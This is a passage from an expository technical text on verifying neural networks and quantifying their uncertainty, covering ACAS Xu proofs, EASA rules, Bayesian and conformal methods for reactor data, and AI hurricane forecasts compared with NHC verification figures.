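A correct proof is only as useful as the property it proves. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching head-on, but its formal definition covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The proof is a useful check that the network is consistent, but a property about avoiding collisions would have to cover the earlier moments when a turn can still help.

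A proof that following ACAS Xu's advisories prevents collisions would have to include how the aircraft move, because the system issues a series of advisories and each turn changes the inputs for the next one. Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work. Some newer tools, including CORA and NNV, can analyse a network together with equations for the vehicle it controls. The proof would depend on those equations, so engineers would still need to validate them against real flights, along with the assumptions about sensor errors and how the intruder's pilot will respond.

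Translating a requirement into numbers is harder still for language. One set of competition problems concerns small classifiers that screen questions to chatbots, including medical ones. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew a box around their points, and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved that it does for 418 boxes and that it does not for 662. Even when the answer is the same throughout a box, a new rewording with the same meaning may fall outside it.

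ACAS Xu is easier to verify than most networks because engineers can describe its inputs in feet and degrees and compare its advice with a table. The proofs concern only inputs and outputs, so they are not affected by Coveney and Highfield's objection that a network's weights have no physical meaning. They verify a limited set of properties but do not replace validation, because they include no observations of real encounters.

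### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, the range of conditions it is meant for. Developers should show that:

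- their data are representative and correctly labelled
- the model works on new data and tolerates disturbances
- tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases
- someone will monitor the system in service for declining performance and changes in the data.

The questions about data would be unusually easy to answer for the ACAS Xu networks, because their training data came from the table. It would be harder to determine whether the table's advice is right.

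The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA distinguishes systems that assist people, systems that act under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. A network that advises a remote pilot would probably belong to the first group, and one that steers the aircraft itself to the second or third. EASA warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with training and the means to override the system. A software tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks all its outputs, much as a theorem can be used because a proof checker has accepted it.

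Much of this is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and a second proposal would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June adds operations with no human present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

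EASA's conference paper does not require formal proofs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for developers, but that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting them. A developer who has proved properties like those of ACAS Xu would therefore still have to convince the regulator that the properties are relevant and that the proof applies to the software on the aircraft.

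## Putting error bars on a network with millions of weights

The proofs about ACAS Xu show that a network's output stays within stated limits, but not how far a prediction may be from the truth. The CovidSim auditors addressed this question by giving each important parameter a plausible range. To do the same for a network, analysts have to decide how uncertain each weight is, without a physical meaning to guide them. Most methods use the training data to determine which weights are plausible. Conformal prediction ignores the weights and bases its error bars on the network's errors on past cases.

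### A framework for nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have compared many of these methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts safety calculations that give a best estimate and its uncertainty, so a network that gives only a single number is of limited use to these engineers.

A common test problem is predicting the critical heat flux in a reactor, where boiling water carries heat away from the fuel. Above this rate of heating, steam blankets the hot surface or the film of water on it dries out, and much less heat reaches the water. The fuel's metal casing can then overheat and fail. Engineers have to keep the heat flux below the critical value by a margin that depends on how uncertain the prediction is.

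*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a VVUQ framework for these models. Curated data takes the place of a simulation's mathematical model, and testing on held-out data serves as validation. Developers set aside another part of the data, confusingly called validation data, to choose the network's design, such as the number of layers. The framework also covers whether developers can explain the model's decisions to non-specialists, whether the model is consistent with known physics, whether others can reproduce it, and whether it suits its intended conditions of use.

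Wu and colleagues call the framework tentative and note that very few quantitative measures exist for applying VVUQ to machine learning. Developers can therefore use the framework to decide what to examine, but it does not define what counts as passing, and Coveney and Highfield's claim depends on that definition.

The framework lists five sources of uncertainty in a network's predictions: noisy data, gaps in the data, use outside the range of the data, an unsuitable design, and randomness in training. Analysts can usually estimate only their combined effect. All five may affect predictions for SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. Its operators measure the neutron flux by irradiating copper wires in the core, with a statistical error of about 7%. The control rods can move through a range of 600 millimetres, but the records cover only about 100 millimetres of it, and unevenly.

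### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Before seeing any data, the analyst chooses a prior distribution, which describes which weights are plausible. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior probability of each setting of the weights by how well that setting predicts the data.

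A model with one weight predicts y = w × x, where w is initially equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. One measurement at x = 1 gives y = 2.1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. This changes the probabilities of the three values to about 7%, 77% and 16%. The prediction at x = 1 is then about 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from the uncertainty in w. At x = 10, farther from the data, the prediction is about 21 and the standard deviation grows, as it should, to 4.7.

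This calculation is impossible for a large network, because even if each of a million weights could take only two values, there would be 2^1,000,000 combinations. Developers therefore usually assume that each weight follows a bell curve, and train its centre and width. The training penalises both a poor fit to the data and distance from the prior. To make a prediction, they draw a full set of weights from the curves, run the network, and repeat this perhaps 200 times. The spread of the outputs is the uncertainty.

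Monte Carlo dropout is simpler to set up. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the network many times on the same input, and measure the spread of the outputs.

The size of that spread depends on how many units the developer chooses to drop. Suppose two units contribute 4 and 6, which add up to a prediction of 10. If each unit has a 50% chance of being off, and doubles its contribution when it is on, the possible outputs are 0, 8, 12 and 20. The mean is still 10 and the standard deviation is 7.2. If the chance is 10%, and the adjustment is correspondingly smaller, the standard deviation is 2.4. Retraining the network at each dropout rate would change these figures, but the error bar would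 still depend on the rate the developer chose.

For an ensemble, developers train several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. Each network can also estimate the noise in the data, in which case

total variance = average of the networks' noise variances + variance of their predictions

Suppose five networks predict 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, each with a noise standard deviation of 3. The total variance is the noise variance plus the variance of the predictions, 9 + 2 = 11, so the standard deviation is 3.3. The variance of the predictions reflects randomness in training and some of the effect of missing data, but not an error that all the networks share.

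### Results on reactor data

*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on measurements of dryout in heated tubes: an ensemble of 20 neural networks, a Bayesian neural network and a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on curves by assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs, and the deep version stacks several Gaussian processes in layers. All three methods were trained on 7,350 measurements.

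| Method | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.9% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Bayesian network | 2.8% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Deep Gaussian process | 6.3% | 9.4% | 2.0% |

If a model's reported uncertainty is correct, the last two columns should be similar. They are similar for the Bayesian network, which also did best on Furlong and colleagues' measure of calibration. The ensemble was the most accurate, but its reported uncertainty was only about half its root-mean-square error. One likely reason is that these 20 networks didn't estimate the noise in the measurements, so the reported uncertainty includes only the spread of their predictions. The deep Gaussian process was the least accurate and badly overconfident.

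Furlong and colleagues then cut the training data to nine measurements. The average errors rose to 35% for the ensemble, 90% for the Bayesian network and 63% for the deep Gaussian process. The predicted standard deviations for the ensemble and the Bayesian network, 24% and 58%, were at least large enough to warn a user. The deep Gaussian process had a predicted standard deviation of only 10%.

They also tried a hybrid, in which an established formula for the critical heat flux gives a first estimate and the networks learn to correct it. With nine measurements, the hybrid ensemble had an average error of 6.1%, slightly better than the 6.9% of the formula alone. This supports Coveney and Highfield's case for combining networks with physical knowledge, at least when data are scarce. But the hybrid's standard deviation was only 1.9%. All 20 networks were correcting the same formula, so they could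 agree closely even if most of the formula's error remained.

Other comparisons differ on which method gives the widest error bars. Yaseen and Wu (2022), in *Quantification of Deep Neural Network Prediction Uncertainties*, trained networks to imitate Bison, a program that simulates nuclear fuel. Each run of Bison took 2.5 hours on 32 processors, so the networks had only 200 runs to learn from. The Bayesian networks usually gave the largest uncertainty. On the SAFARI-1 measurements, Wu and colleagues found that dropout gave the widest intervals and the ensemble the narrowest.

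Neither study reports coverage, the fraction of true values that fall inside the intervals, for these comparisons. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the intervals are too wide or too narrow. The networks also differed in size. For Bison, the Bayesian networks had 10 units in each hidden layer and the dropout networks had up to 500, because each method trained best at a different size. Part of the difference in uncertainty may therefore come from network size rather than the method.

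Wu and colleagues ran one test with a known answer, using artificial data whose noise grew tenfold towards the middle of the range and then shrank again. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates followed this change closely, while dropout's were almost the same everywhere.

Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, do report coverage. They used nearly 23,000 measurements of the critical heat flux from experiments over the past 70 years. On the tenth that they kept for testing, a Bayesian network's 95% intervals covered 95.6% of the measurements. Its average standard deviation was 8.9% of the prediction, which combines 8.6% from noise in the data with 2.2% from uncertainty about the weights:

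√(8.6² + 2.2²) = 8.9

The weights therefore account for only about 6% of the variance. This figure applies to test data from the same experiments as the training data. Uncertainty about the weights should matter more where data are scarce, as in the example with one weight.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty of a network that somebody has already trained. Its main idea is that the data determine a weight precisely if a small change in the weight makes the fit much worse. The loss, which measures how badly the network fits, then curves steeply upwards on both sides of the trained value. The method replaces the true distribution of the weight with a bell curve centred on that value:

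variance = 1 / (curvature of the loss + 1 / prior variance)

Suppose a model has one weight and predicts that weight for every case. If it learns from 100 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the curvature is 100 / 0.1² = 10,000. With a broad prior, the weight's variance is 1 / 10,000, so its standard deviation is 0.01. This agrees with the usual standard error of an average, 0.1 / √100.

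Error bars on a network with a million weights depend on the curvature for every pair of weights, because a change in one weight can make up for a change in another. Storing the full table of 10¹² numbers in single precision would take about 4 terabytes. Active subspace methods avoid building this table.

### Active subspaces

Many changes to a network's weights hardly affect its output. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might multiply its input x by each in turn, so that its output is a × b × x. If a = 1 and b = 6, the output is 6x. Raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.06 gives 1.01 × 5.94 × x = 5.9994x, which is almost the same. Raising a by 0.06 and b by 0.01 gives about 6.37x. Only one direction of change in the weights matters here, six parts a to one part b. In a larger network, the set of such directions is called an active subspace.

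Flynn, Jantre and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, published in September, find the directions from gradients. A gradient lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. The method has four steps:

1. Start from the trained network, change its weights slightly at random, pick a training case and calculate the gradient. Repeat this a few hundred times.
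2. Find the directions that the gradients have most in common, and keep the first few.
3. Put a prior distribution on the distance to move along each direction, and update it with the training data.
4. Draw settings from the updated distribution, run the network with each, and measure the spread of the outputs.

Storing 128 gradients for a network with 30 million weights takes about 15 gigabytes of memory, and the standard method ran out of memory on networks above roughly this size. Flynn and colleagues assign each weight at random to one of 256 groups and change all the weights in a group together, some upwards and some downwards. Each gradient then needs only 256 numbers, which let them find active subspaces for networks of up to 500 million weights.

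The largest network was a test of memory, and the quality of the error bars was measured on much smaller ones. On five standard data sets, networks with about 7,000 to 15,000 weights and 16 active directions gave 95% intervals that covered between 94% and 98% of the test cases on average. Directions chosen at random did almost as well on several of the data sets, with coverage between 91% and 97%. The intervals also allow for noise in the measurements, which may explain why the choice of directions made little difference. With much stronger compression, random directions did clearly worse.

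In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) combined active subspaces with the Laplace approximation. Their method looks for the directions in which the loss curves most steeply by multiplying the table of curvatures by one direction at a time, without storing the full table. It gives each direction its own bell curve, samples weights from these curves, and runs the full network with each sample. Edeling and Coveney add directions one at a time until the middle 90% of the outputs covers at least 90% of a separate set of calibration cases.

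They compared two ways of weighing the data against the prior. The standard way adds up the loss over all the training cases, so the uncertainty in the weights shrinks as data accumulate. Their alternative uses the average loss, which doesn't grow with the number of cases. In the one-weight example, the standard deviation would be 0.1 however many measurements there were.

| Problem | Weights | Directions needed with average loss | Directions needed with total loss |
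|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve, 50 training cases | 2,701 | 2 | 31 |
| Artificial curve, 1,000 training cases | 2,701 | 2 | 43 |
| Strength of concrete, 927 training cases | About 1 million | 3 | Not reached with 50 |

Two or three directions are remarkably few for networks of this size. But Edeling and Coveney measured coverage on the same cases they had used to choose the number of directions, only 103 of them for concrete. The method adds directions until coverage on those cases reaches 90%, so this result is no evidence that coverage would reach 90% on new cases.

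### Uncertainty about the weights or noise in the data?

Another weakness of the comparison between the two ways of weighing the data is that the intervals reflect only the spread of the sampled networks' outputs, although the calibration cases also contain noise. A conventional Bayesian interval for a new measurement would include both.

With the total loss, d directions add an average variance of at most d × σ² / N to the output, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and N is the number of training cases. For 50 directions and 1,000 cases, this gives a standard deviation of at most 0.22σ. An interval of two of these standard deviations either way leaves out the noise itself, so it would cover only about a third of new measurements, even if the network had learned the curve perfectly. Edeling and Coveney ran this case with a simplified version of the network and found coverage of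 about 40%. Adding the known noise to the interval should raise coverage to about 95% if the network fits the curve well.

With the average loss, the limit is d × σ², whatever the number of cases. One or two directions can then produce a spread about as large as the noise, which probably explains why so few are enough. The method gives intervals of a useful width, but it does so by using uncertainty about the weights in place of noise. The intervals also stay about the same width as data accumulate, so a developer can't use them to tell whether more data would help. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that the two approaches define different distributions, and that the standard one isn't wrong to narrow with more data.

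Their third test could not measure coverage because there were no true answers to compare with. They applied the method to a network with 1.6 million weights that writes the chemical formulas of new molecules, one symbol at a time. With the original weights, 8,692 of 10,000 formulas were chemically valid. With the average loss, the number fell to 6,863 for one direction, 5,279 for two and 4,435 for three. With the total loss, it hardly changed. The choice of loss therefore determined whether the uncertainty about the weights seemed negligible or large enough to make about half the formulas invalid, and the test could not show which was right.

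### Are there too many weights?

Active subspaces partly address the objection that networks have too many weights. They make the calculation feasible, and the results suggest that few weights matter much. In the concrete network, 0.1% of the weights accounted for about 95% of the sensitivity. But each direction in an active subspace is a mixture of weights, so nobody can measure it in an experiment the way epidemiologists can measure a latent period.

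A distribution over weights is also an indirect way to describe uncertainty about predictions. The smallest network that Edeling and Coveney tested has two hidden layers of 50 units, and reordering the units within each layer gives about 10¹²⁹ settings of the weights that compute the same function. Uncertainty about which of these settings training found doesn't matter to anyone who uses the predictions.

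Different functions can fit the data equally well but disagree on new cases, and this uncertainty matters. Edeling and Coveney point out that a Laplace approximation explores only the surroundings of one trained network. It can therefore miss these alternatives. An ensemble of networks trained from many starting points may find some of them. In either case, users need a range for the prediction, and the range is only as good as its coverage on independent data. Analysts can produce such a range without considering the weights.

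### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model, because it uses only the model's predictions and the true outcomes. Suppose a network predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. The hospital takes 99 past patients who were not in the training data and calculates the size of the network's error for each. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, the interval for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus 3 days.

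This interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value if the new patient is like the other 99, because the new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original errors. The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the network to be accurate, though a poor network's intervals may be too wide to use.

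The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients. One hospital's 99 patients may be unusually easy or hard to predict, so the true coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. When Cazzola and colleagues repeated a similar calculation 10,000 times with 100 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the coverage varied as the theory predicts.

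The simple method gives every case an interval of the same width. An adaptive version trains a second model to predict the size of each error, then divides each calibration error by that prediction. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.8, a patient with a predicted error of 1 day gets an interval of 1.8 days either way, and one with a predicted error of 4 days gets 7.2 days either way. Cazzola and colleagues compared both versions with networks that estimate their own noise, again with a target of 95%.

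| Method | Coverage of test data | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 93.1% | ± 31% |
| Conformal, adaptive | 96.9% | ± 23% |
| Network that estimates noise | 97.2% | ± 21% |
| Bayesian network that estimates noise | 95.6% | ± 18% |

Cazzola and colleagues attribute the first row's shortfall to the constant width, but a constant width can still give the right coverage on average. With their 300 calibration cases, chance alone gives coverage a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so 93.1% isn't surprising.

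The adaptive intervals also agreed with the physics. They were widest, sometimes more than 100% either way, for conditions between those where steam blankets the surface and those where the water film dries out. Training networks to give the ends of the interval directly was less dependable. In one version, the upper end was below the prediction in 598 cases.

### An average, and only for similar cases

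Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage over all patients, but not for each patient or group. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are adults and 10% are children. If the intervals cover 96% of the adults and 36% of the children, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%, so the guarantee still holds.

*PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem on 17 data sets. Three conformal methods reached their target of 90% coverage on every data set as a whole, but the constant-width version fell short in several subgroups. An adaptive version did well in the subgroups, but its intervals were wider overall. The paper's own method trains up to 1,000 models on resampled data and multiplies the spread of their predictions by a common factor, so the intervals widen most where the models disagree. It met the target in the subgroups with intervals 10–20% narrower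 on average than those of the constant-width and adaptive methods. For house prices in Miami, adding a fixed amount to every interval instead of multiplying by a common factor left coverage below the target for houses larger than 2,850 square feet.

These results come from splitting each data set at random, which suits the method's main assumption. The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally likely to occur in any order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and a hospital changes its record-keeping in a way that doubles their typical size. Intervals that covered 90% of patients would then cover about 59%, or about 42% if the errors tripled. The change can't be detected from the network's output because the intervals look the same as before.

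Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If a hospital begins to treat more elderly patients, for example, the elderly patients among the calibration cases count for more. This requires a good estimate of how the mix of patients has changed, and enough calibration cases that resemble the new patients. The weighting doesn't help if the same kind of patient now stays longer.

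A random split can easily hide the problem, as the reactor studies show. Cazzola and colleagues divided the measurements so that each experiment contributed to both the training and test data. A stricter test would leave out whole experiments and check coverage on those. Even that test would cover only water flowing through single heated tubes, whereas a reactor has bundles of fuel rods. Furlong and colleagues leave the step from tubes to bundles for future work.

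The most direct remedy is to calibrate again under the new conditions. A hospital can do this within weeks, because it soon learns how long its patients stayed. A reactor operator can't deliberately exceed the critical heat flux to collect new prediction errors, so the measurements have to come from test facilities. One facility, which provided the test conditions for part of Yaseen and Wu's study, uses full-size bundles of electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel.

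## AI weather and hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters learn within days how far off each forecast was, whereas a reactor operator can't deliberately create the conditions needed to measure a network's errors. Public agencies already act on forecasts from networks whose weights have no physical meaning. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has used AI models in its real-time work since June 2025. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025.

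A physics-based model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI model starts from the same state but uses relationships learned from decades of past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models have no physics built in and instead find subtle patterns in historical records.

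### A test repeated every six hours

Weather services commonly start a new global forecast every six hours, or 1,460 times a year. On a grid with points 28 kilometres apart, each forecast covers about a million places, which gives more than a billion tests a year. These tests are not fully independent, because errors in neighbouring places and on successive days are related, but they still provide far more evidence than the CovidSim auditors or the glacier modellers had.

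Developers can also test a model on weather that happened after its training data ended. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the type of network behind Google DeepMind's forecasts. The researchers chose its design using 2022 as a trial year, then trained it on data up to the end of 2022 and tested it on 2023. This is external validation in time. A random split would put days from the same storm in both the training and the test data.

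Quick feedback on forecasts helps only if the observations are reliable. Alet and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they lacked confidence in the rainfall data available for comparison.

### How DeepMind's ensemble works

DeepMind's network produces one possible future, or ensemble member, in four steps:

1. Take the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, with 84 numbers for each grid point, such as temperature and wind at various heights.
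2. Draw 32 random numbers and use them to adjust the network's layers slightly.
3. Predict the state six hours ahead.
4. Repeat from the newest two states, with new random numbers, until the forecast reaches day 15.

Starting again with different random numbers gives another ensemble member. Alet and colleagues made 56 members, 14 from each of four separately trained networks with about 180 million weights each. The random numbers represent aleatoric uncertainty, including the effects of weather too small for the grid to show. Differences between the four networks represent epistemic uncertainty, as in other ensembles of networks. One of the original networks produced unstable forecasts in the trial year, so Alet and colleagues replaced it with one trained from a different random seed.

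Training scores each location separately, so it doesn't directly penalise an implausible overall map, such as one with a gale at one point and calm air at the next. But the same 32 random numbers affect the entire globe, which makes whole weather systems shift together. Alet and colleagues think this is why the ensemble members look realistic, although some maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern left by the network's internal grid. ECMWF trains its AI ensemble with a similar score but draws separate random numbers for each location.

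For hurricanes, DeepMind added records of nearly 5,000 past storms to the training data, so its model predicts a storm's position, wind speed and size directly. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a single AI chip. The company ran ensembles of 50 forecasts in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, enough to include rare outcomes such as sudden strengthening.

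### Scoring an ensemble

An ensemble should be close to the outcome and also show how uncertain it is. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures both:

score = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are members drawn at random, and E means the average. Lower scores are better. Suppose two members predict 20 and 24 degrees and the actual temperature is 23. The members miss by 3 and 1 degrees, an average of 2. Two random draws are the same member half the time and 4 degrees apart the other half, so the average distance between draws is also 2. The score is 2 minus half of 2, or 1 degree.

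| Members | Average miss | Half the average distance between draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 24 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 and 24 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 and 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 13 and 33 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The third ensemble is overconfident and the fourth is too vague, and both score worse than the first. Over many forecasts, a model gets the best average score by drawing its ensemble members from the true distribution of outcomes, so developers can use the score for training as well as testing.

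DeepMind trains with only two members at a time and uses a "fair" version of the formula, which compares only different members. For 20 and 24 this gives 2 − 2 = 0, and any pair on opposite sides of the outcome also scores 0. The network draws its members independently, so one member's value can't depend on the other's, and both can fall on the same side. If each member is equally likely to be 20 or 24, half the pairs score 0, a quarter score 3 and a quarter score 1. The average is 1, as in the original formula.

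On the 2023 test data, the new model had a better CRPS than GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble, for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast length. The average improvement was 6.5%. GenCast had outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

### Spread, error and the value of a forecast

A simpler check compares the spread of the ensemble members with the error of their average. If the members typically lie 2 degrees from their average, that average should typically be off by about 2 degrees. If it is off by 4, the ratio of spread to error is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. Alet and colleagues report ratios close to 1 throughout the 15-day forecast.

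This ratio is an average over all places and days, so it could still be 1 for an ensemble that is too wide in calm weather and too narrow in storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons. The best one predicted the storms' paths better than physics-based forecasts did, but biases in storm strength and errors in calibration remained.

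The NHC uses its own past errors to draw the "cone" on its public maps. It sets the radius so that two-thirds of its official forecasts over the previous five years would have fallen inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 176 kilometres at three days and 370 at five. Like constant-width conformal prediction, this gives every storm the same margin, however predictable it is. A large ensemble could give each storm its own margin if it is well calibrated for hurricanes and not only for ordinary weather.

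Forecasters can also measure how much a forecast helps someone who has to act. Suppose preparing for a storm costs 1 unit and an unprepared hit costs 10, so preparing is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 10%. Storms hit on 5 of 100 occasions. Never preparing costs 50 units, always preparing costs 100, and perfect foresight costs 5. A forecast that leads people to prepare 12 times and miss one storm costs 12 + 10 = 22. Its relative economic value is

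value = (50 − 22) / (50 − 5) = 0.62

where 0 means no better than knowing only how often storms hit, and 1 means perfect. For whether a cyclone's centre would pass through a given area, Alet and colleagues' model was more valuable than GenCast at almost every ratio of costs. The gain was largest when preparing is cheap compared with the possible loss, which is the usual situation before a hurricane.

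### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

The NHC publishes an evaluation of its forecasts after every season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare forecasts made at the same times for the same storms with the storms' reconstructed paths. Converted from nautical miles, the average position errors for 2025 in kilometres were:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
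|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 58 | 151 | 312 | 51 | 97 | 207 |
| DeepMind | 49 | 123 | 321 | 51 | 84 | 162 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 | 190 | 323 | 65 | 131 | 252 |
| US global model, physics-based | 85 | 238 | 671 | 56 | 145 | 295 |
| Baseline | 164 | 544 | 794 | 133 | 428 | 748 |

Cangialosi and colleagues define skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a baseline forecast. The baseline uses only a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, skill was 77% for DeepMind and 72% for the official forecast.

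Based on storms from 2023 and 2024, DeepMind says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The NHC's figures for 2025 support this. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day error was 123 kilometres, close to the two-day error of 121 kilometres for ECMWF's physics-based model. But at five days, DeepMind had almost no advantage over ECMWF in the Atlantic, and the official forecast was slightly better than both.

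DeepMind's advantage was smaller for wind speed. The average errors in kilometres per hour were:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 17 | 27 | 38 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
| DeepMind | 17 | 27 | 41 | 16 | 24 | 31 |
| US regional hurricane model, physics-based | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 27 | 55 | 65 | 23 | 38 | 48 |
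| Baseline | 25 | 57 | 69 | 22 | 36 | 45 |

The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of these are successive forecasts of the same storm. NHC forecasters could consult DeepMind's model while writing the official forecast, so the tables don't show how well the forecasters would have done without it.

According to NOAA, the US agency that includes the NHC, the official forecast four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 predicted a major hurricane over the west of the island, with a position error of 20 kilometres. DeepMind's forecasts of the storm's path were about as accurate as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of every other individual model.

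*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm position had errors as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's wind forecasts were about as good as the NHC's, and a method that combines several models and corrects for their past biases did better than both.

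Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. Only one Atlantic storm became a hurricane in 2026, compared with ten in the eastern Pacific (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). For the Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). This one correct forecast is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results from the two seasons.

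### Why AI models make storms too weak

A model that forecasts a storm's path well may still forecast its strength poorly. ECMWF's AI model predicted paths well in 2025, but Lowry reports that its wind forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms.

One cause is training models to minimise squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 200 km/h in the town it hits and 40 km/h in the other. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 120 km/h for both towns, which describes a much weaker storm than either of the two possible ones. The predicted storm's centre may still be close to the average of the possible paths.

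The experiment in ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* supports the idea that training matters. A model whose final stage of training used sequences of several forecast steps predicted storms' paths well but greatly underestimated their strength. A version without that stage kept most of the accuracy on paths. Its forecasts of strength were comparable to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours.

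The coarse grid is another possible cause, because the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. But DeepMind's model also works with 28-kilometre data and predicts strength well, probably because it learned from records of actual storms. The company says that why the model is so accurate at this resolution is an open research question.

*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes ECMWF's learned correction for the underestimate of storm strength. Lowry says it cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. When he wrote his article, the correction applied only to ECMWF's single AI forecast, and he advised caution about weak storms in ECMWF's AI ensemble.

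### The missing butterfly effect

Tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow into large differences, which is known as the butterfly effect. The speed of this growth limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If errors of every size doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by about ten doublings, or 20 days. If the smallest errors double every hour instead, the same improvement adds only about ten hours.

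Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested whether small differences in starting conditions grow in Pangu-Weather, an AI model developed by Huawei, as they do in physics-based simulations. When the changes were very small, the AI model completely missed the rapid early growth seen in the simulations. If the atmosphere behaved as the AI model does, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit. When the changes were as large as today's uncertainty about the starting conditions, the AI model largely agreed with the simulations.

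Today's instruments never give a weather service nearly perfect starting conditions, so the missing error growth does little harm to its daily forecasts. But a government that used such a model to decide whether better satellites were worth the money could greatly overestimate their benefit. Forecasters also could not get a realistic ensemble from such a model by making tiny changes to its starting conditions.

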